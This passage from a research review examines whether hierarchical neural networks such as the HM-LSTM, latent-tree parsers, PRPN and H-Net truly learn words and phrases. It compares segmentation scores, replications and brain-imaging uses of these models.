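| Unigram Bayesian model | 63.3 | 50.4 | 56.1 | 2.93 |
| Bigram Bayesian model | 53.0 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 2.55 |
| Segmental neural language model | 81.3 | 77.5 | 79.3 | 2.54 |

An F1 of 10.1 is very low. The HM-LSTM produced about 1.6 segments for each real word (recall divided by precision). Real words in this corpus average about 2.9 phonemes, so its segments averaged about 1.7. In the middle of a sentence, a detector that placed boundaries at random at that rate would recover about 14 per cent of two-phoneme words and about 6 per cent of three-phoneme words. It would do better on one-phoneme words and at the edges of sentences, where one boundary is already known. The HM-LSTM's recall of 13.3 per cent is therefore not clearly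 better than chance.

A plain LSTM identified word boundaries far better than the HM-LSTM, using a simple rule that puts boundaries where the next character is most surprising. Chung and colleagues thought they saw a similar principle in "telephone". An ordinary network could therefore learn the information about words, and the HM-LSTM's detectors either failed to pick it up or put their boundaries elsewhere for other reasons.

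The result is limited partly because it is one row in a comparison that Kawakami and colleagues designed to introduce their own model. The training corpus is also small, at about 104,000 phonemes compared with about 5 million characters for the Penn Treebank, and an HM-LSTM may need more text before its boundary detectors stabilize. Kawakami and colleagues tuned the HM-LSTM carefully for prediction, as they did all the models. That was the right choice for this question, since the original claim was that good segments emerge from learning to predict.

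That HM-LSTM has no prediction score, so its row cannot show whether segment quality and prediction go together, but the other rows give some evidence. The bigram Bayesian model, which builds a vocabulary and takes the previous word into account, predicted almost as well as the segmental neural model (2.55 against 2.54), but its F1 was 22 points lower. The unigram version, which ignores the previous word, predicted much worse than the bigram version, yet their F1 scores were less than a point apart. Because the models differ in kind, this comparison is looser than the one between two slopes, but it uses real word boundaries.

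Tuning a model for prediction can even make it worse at finding words. A bigram Bayesian model reached an F1 of 72.3 with settings that earlier researchers had chosen by judgement, but 56.9 when Kawakami and colleagues chose the settings by prediction. Another model fell from 71.5 to 11.5 when they tuned it for prediction instead of segmentation. Their own model avoided this trade-off by using a stored list of frequent character strings and a penalty on long segments. Removing both lowered its F1 from 79.3 to 42.5.

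Word boundaries can help a network learn language. In *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?*, Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2022) trained LSTMs on characters, phonemes, parts of words and whole words, with and without gold boundaries. Leaving out the boundaries lowered relative performance by between 2 and 28 per cent, depending on the task. Boundaries found automatically, without training on gold boundaries, also helped on two of the three tasks, even when they were only moderately accurate.

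Another possible reading of the 2018 result is that good segments help prediction, but none of the re-run networks had them, so comparing those networks could not show the benefit. The firing rates make it quite likely that none had good segments at the first layer. In the six HM-LSTM runs that used layer normalisation and trained properly, at least 42 per cent of the first detector's boundaries must have missed the ends of words. In the two of those runs where it fired most often, the figure was at least 72 per cent.

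## What the study implies for models said to be interpretable by design

When people call a model such as the HM-LSTM interpretable, they may mean that a reader can see the structure it produces, that this structure matches real linguistic units, or that the model performs well because of the structure. The HM-LSTM's structure is visible by design, and Kádár and colleagues did not question that. Their evidence that the structure does not match linguistic units is thin. Their best evidence is on whether the structure explains the model's performance, and it comes from the two runs with different slopes but equal scores.

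That pair of runs doesn't show that a trained network doesn't use its own segments. Moving the boundaries in a finished network might make its predictions much worse, because its upper layers were trained on summaries that arrive at particular points. A network trained with the other boundaries from the start could still have done as well. Kádár and colleagues retrained the network for each variant and did not move boundaries in a finished one. Anyone who wants to explain a particular prediction by the network's boundaries needs that experiment, though a linguist looking for units does not.

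### Trees learned from a task

Kádár and colleagues thought their findings were not unique to the HM-LSTM. They compared them with those of *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (Williams, Drozdov and Bowman, 2017), which studied two models that build a tree over the words of a sentence. Each model combines the words' vectors up the tree into one vector for the whole sentence. It then predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Training uses no correct trees, so the models learn to build trees only by getting better at this task.

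ST-Gumbel repeatedly merges the adjacent pair of words or phrases that it scores highest, and trains with a variant of the straight-through estimator. RL-SPINN moves through the sentence from left to right, decides at each step whether to read another word or merge the last two items, and trains with REINFORCE. Williams and colleagues trained each model five times, with different starting weights and settings, on nearly a million sentence pairs. They compared the resulting trees with those in the Wall Street Journal part of the Penn Treebank, using an F1 score that counts matching phrases. They also used F1 to measure how closely trees from different runs of the same model agreed.

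| Source of the trees | Task accuracy (%) | F1 against treebank | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel, learned from the task | 69.5 | 19.0 | 49.9 |
| RL-SPINN, learned from the task | 67.3 | 13.2 | 92.7 |
| SPINN-NC, learned from a parser's trees | 68.1 | 54.3 | 73.2 |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 21.3 | 32.6 |
| Plain LSTM, no trees | 69.1 | none | none |

The accuracies are for the best of five runs, while the trained models' F1 scores are averages. ST-Gumbel did best on the task, though its trees matched the treebank slightly less well than random trees did. Its runs agreed with each other more than random trees do, but far less than those of SPINN-NC, which combines vectors in the same way. Some of that agreement came from an odd tendency to join the first two words of a sentence. This happened in 77 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent for random trees, and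 produced phrases such as "Kings frequently".

RL-SPINN shows why agreement between runs is a poor sign of quality. Its runs agreed almost perfectly because nearly all its trees branched to the left. It therefore merged words in the order they came, which made it roughly equivalent to an ordinary recurrent network. If someone repeated the HM-LSTM runs and found stable boundaries, they would still have to check those boundaries against words.

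The results with random trees also suggest that performance depended little on good structure. The same network scored 68.0 with random trees and 68.2 with a parser's trees. All these networks had an extra layer that gave each word some context before the tree was used. Without that layer the gap grew to 1.4 points, so good trees may help more when the network has no other way to combine neighbouring words.

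Williams and colleagues suggest that ST-Gumbel's own trees may help it in some way that has little to do with grammar. But it beat the plain LSTM by only 0.4 points, and without the context layer it scored slightly below SPINN-NC. On an older dataset it beat SPINN-NC with or without that layer. The case against these two models is stronger than that against the HM-LSTM because Williams and colleagues scored the trees and repeated the runs.

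### A parsing language model that did better

In *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018) re-ran a different model, the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN), and reached a more favourable result. Shen and others had built the PRPN to predict the next word. Part of the network estimates a "syntactic distance" between neighbouring words, and large distances mark the main breaks in a sentence.

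The original experiment by Shen and others had serious flaws. They used one configuration for prediction and another for parsing, and they tuned and trained the parsing version on what was in effect the test text. Htut and colleagues took the published code, separated training from test text, and trained each version from five random starts. The version meant for prediction parsed better than the one meant for parsing. Its average F1 was 37.4, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, against 21.3 for random trees. Its best run found 64 per cent of noun phrases, compared with 22 per cent for random trees.

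*Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) confirms the replication, and *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction* (2019) describes PRPN as particularly consistent across runs. So the HM-LSTM's failure does not mean that all such models fail, and a network can learn structure well above chance by predicting text.

It is less clear whether PRPN predicts well because of that structure. When Htut and colleagues trained the prediction version for longer on the same text, perplexity improved from 81.6 to 61.4 and F1 rose from 33.4 to 37.4. But a version trained on the entailment sentences reached an F1 of 38.3 on the newspaper text with a perplexity of about 800. The perplexities are not comparable, because that version had a much larger vocabulary and was tested on unfamiliar text. Still, it parsed the newspaper's sentences about as well as the other version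 while predicting them very badly.

*A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) raises a serious objection to the algorithm that Htut and colleagues and several other groups used to turn distances into trees. The algorithm gives each word a score, splits the sentence just before the word with the highest score, and then treats each part the same way. But that word still has the highest score in the right-hand part, so the next split separates it from everything after it. The trees therefore tend to nest to the right. English trees do too, so the algorithm can do well in evaluations by matching a property of English that the network never learned.

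Dyer and colleagues then applied the algorithm to an ordinary LSTM, using its forget gate values as scores. It reached an F1 of 47.0, against 47.7 for the ordered-neurons LSTM, which was designed to capture phrase structure. When they switched to a mirror-image algorithm that favours trees nesting to the left, the ordinary LSTM fell to 33.8. The 47.7 came from the second of the ordered-neurons LSTM's three layers. The other two gave 20.0 and 36.6, so a reader would need correct trees to know which layer to use.

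Dyer and colleagues did not re-test PRPN, and the bias alone probably can't explain its result. In their simulation, the trees that the algorithm built from random scores were only 1.6 points better than uniformly random trees, while PRPN's were 16 points better. The LSTM's 13-point drop shows that the bias can matter much more when the scores carry some information. PRPN probably learned some syntax, but it may not have needed its special design. Kawakami and colleagues' test on words raises the same doubt about the HM-LSTM, because a plain LSTM also did far better there than the network with built-in boundaries.

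### Time scales and linguistic units in brain research

Some brain researchers use the HM-LSTM because its layers change at different rates, much as some areas of the brain seem to respond to short stretches of speech and others to long ones. Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, scanned 34 people while they listened to an hour-long German story. They also trained an ordinary LSTM and an HM-LSTM, each with five layers, on more than 130 million words of text, using words instead of characters as input. Citing Kádár and colleagues, they left out the HM-LSTM's top-down connection. The LSTM correctly predicted the next word of the story 13 per cent of the time and the HM-LSTM 12 per cent.

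Schmitt and colleagues calculated how surprising each word was according to one layer at a time, and looked for places where brain activity rose with that surprise. For the HM-LSTM, these places shifted from the temporal lobe towards the parietal lobe as the layers got higher, by about 12 millimetres per layer in the left hemisphere. The LSTM's layers showed no such order. The two models were nearly equal in accuracy, so better overall prediction cannot explain the difference.

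Schmitt and colleagues tested the time scales directly by scrambling the preceding text, leaving stretches of between 1 and 256 words intact, and measuring how much each layer gained from longer stretches. Higher layers gained more in the HM-LSTM but not in the LSTM. This is good evidence that the HM-LSTM's layers work at different time scales, and it requires no assumption about words or phrases. Schmitt and colleagues caution that the network's events need not match the ones people would mark.

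The brain result is less certain. The LSTM's upper layers predicted much worse on their own than its lower ones, so poor estimates of surprise may partly explain why the LSTM's layers showed no order in the brain. The HM-LSTM did not predict brain activity significantly better than the LSTM in any area, and it did worse in early auditory cortex. Schmitt and colleagues also used only one trained network of each kind. Another HM-LSTM might have had different time scales, since the layers' firing rates varied so much in the 2018 re-runs.

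Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-talker speech comprehension at different temporal scales*, go further and give each level a linguistic name. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 33 people with normal hearing and 41 with hearing loss at very high frequencies, as they listened to Mandarin excerpts from *The Little Prince* read by one voice or by two at once. Their HM-LSTM takes in phonemes and has four layers, labelled phoneme, syllable, word and phrase. A fifth level, the sentence, comes from the last unit of the fourth layer. Li and colleagues conclude that people with hearing loss have trouble with phonemes, syllables and sentences when they hear two voices at once, but not with words and phrases. This conclusion depends on whether the labels accurately describe what each level represents.

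The network appears to have learned its boundaries. Li and colleagues write that a layer updates when a boundary "is detected" in the layer below, and they list no boundaries among the network's inputs or training targets. They trained it on 10,000 pairs of sentences to decide whether the second sentence follows the first, and it was correct for 83 per cent of pairs from the story. This task doesn't require a boundary at the end of a syllable or word.

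Li and colleagues had real boundaries for the story. The speech synthesiser supplied the phoneme and syllable boundaries, a native speaker marked the words, and a parser marked the phrases for a native speaker to check. A separate EEG analysis using these boundaries gave a broadly similar pattern, which lends some support to the findings about listeners, although several results fell just short of significance. Li and colleagues did not compare the network's boundaries with the real ones, although this would have been a simple and much more direct check.

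Instead, they tested the labels with 20 four-syllable sentences in which every syllable has the same vowel, such as one meaning "mother scolds horse". Similar sounds clustered in the two lowest layers, which suggests that those layers carry more information about sound. But this doesn't show that the second layer operates on syllables, and it can't distinguish words from phrases. A network with random weights might also pass this test, because its lowest layers are also the closest to the phoneme input.

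Li and colleagues also report weak correlations between activity at the five levels, all below 0.22. At most, this shows that the levels differ, not what each one represents. It may not even show that they differ, because Li and colleagues first reduced each level to 100 principal components, which are summary dimensions whose signs are arbitrary. If they did this separately for each level, as their description suggests, two levels with much the same information could still correlate weakly.

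Later studies also seem to state the labels with more certainty than the studies they cite. Li and colleagues describe the original HM-LSTM as having a word level and a phrase level, which Chung and colleagues had only suggested from pictures. Li and colleagues also cite Schmitt and colleagues' results as a sign that the model captures different linguistic levels. But those results concern time scales, and the network's input was whole words, so it had no phonemes or syllables to detect. A layer that changes every few phonemes is slower than one that changes at every phoneme, whether or not its changes fall at the ends of syllables.

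### Newer models that learn their boundaries

Interest in learned boundaries has revived because large language models usually depend on a list of word pieces that their developers prepare in advance. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, introduced H-Net, which reads raw bytes, groups them into chunks and passes the chunks to a larger network. It places a boundary where the vectors of neighbouring bytes differ enough. A term in the training loss pushes the chunks towards a chosen average length, so a plausible length isn't evidence that the network has discovered words. Hwang and colleagues judge the chunks mainly from pictures, in which the version with one level of chunks puts most boundaries at spaces. But they also trained versions with boundaries fixed in advance, a comparison missing from the 2018 study. At the smaller of two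 model sizes, fixed-length chunks gave 0.780 bits per byte, while boundaries at spaces and learned boundaries both gave 0.755. So the position of the boundaries affects prediction in H-Net, but learning them from English text brought no gain over using the spaces. Two levels of learned chunks gave 0.743, though the extra level may account for some of that gain. On Chinese text, which has no spaces between words, the two-level version had a larger lead over the rule designed for spaces, at 0.703 against 0.748.

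*H-Net++* (2025) compares the segments of models trained on Persian with real morpheme boundaries, and reports an F1 of 73.8 for the new model, 68.4 for the original H-Net and 52.3 for an older byte-level model. It also attributes better language understanding to its segments, but the models differ in other ways too, so the scores can't establish that. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) returns to examples, such as a chunk that keeps "checking" whole where an earlier method splits it after "ch", which are no better as evidence than the pictures of 2016.

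The usual alternative to building in a readable structure is to probe an ordinary network, which also needs controls. In *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi found that conclusions from probing depend on the method, and argued that researchers should also report results for an untrained network. The same baseline would be useful for the HM-LSTM, whose detectors produce boundaries even before training. Scoring those boundaries against real words would show how much of the final segmentation the network had learned.
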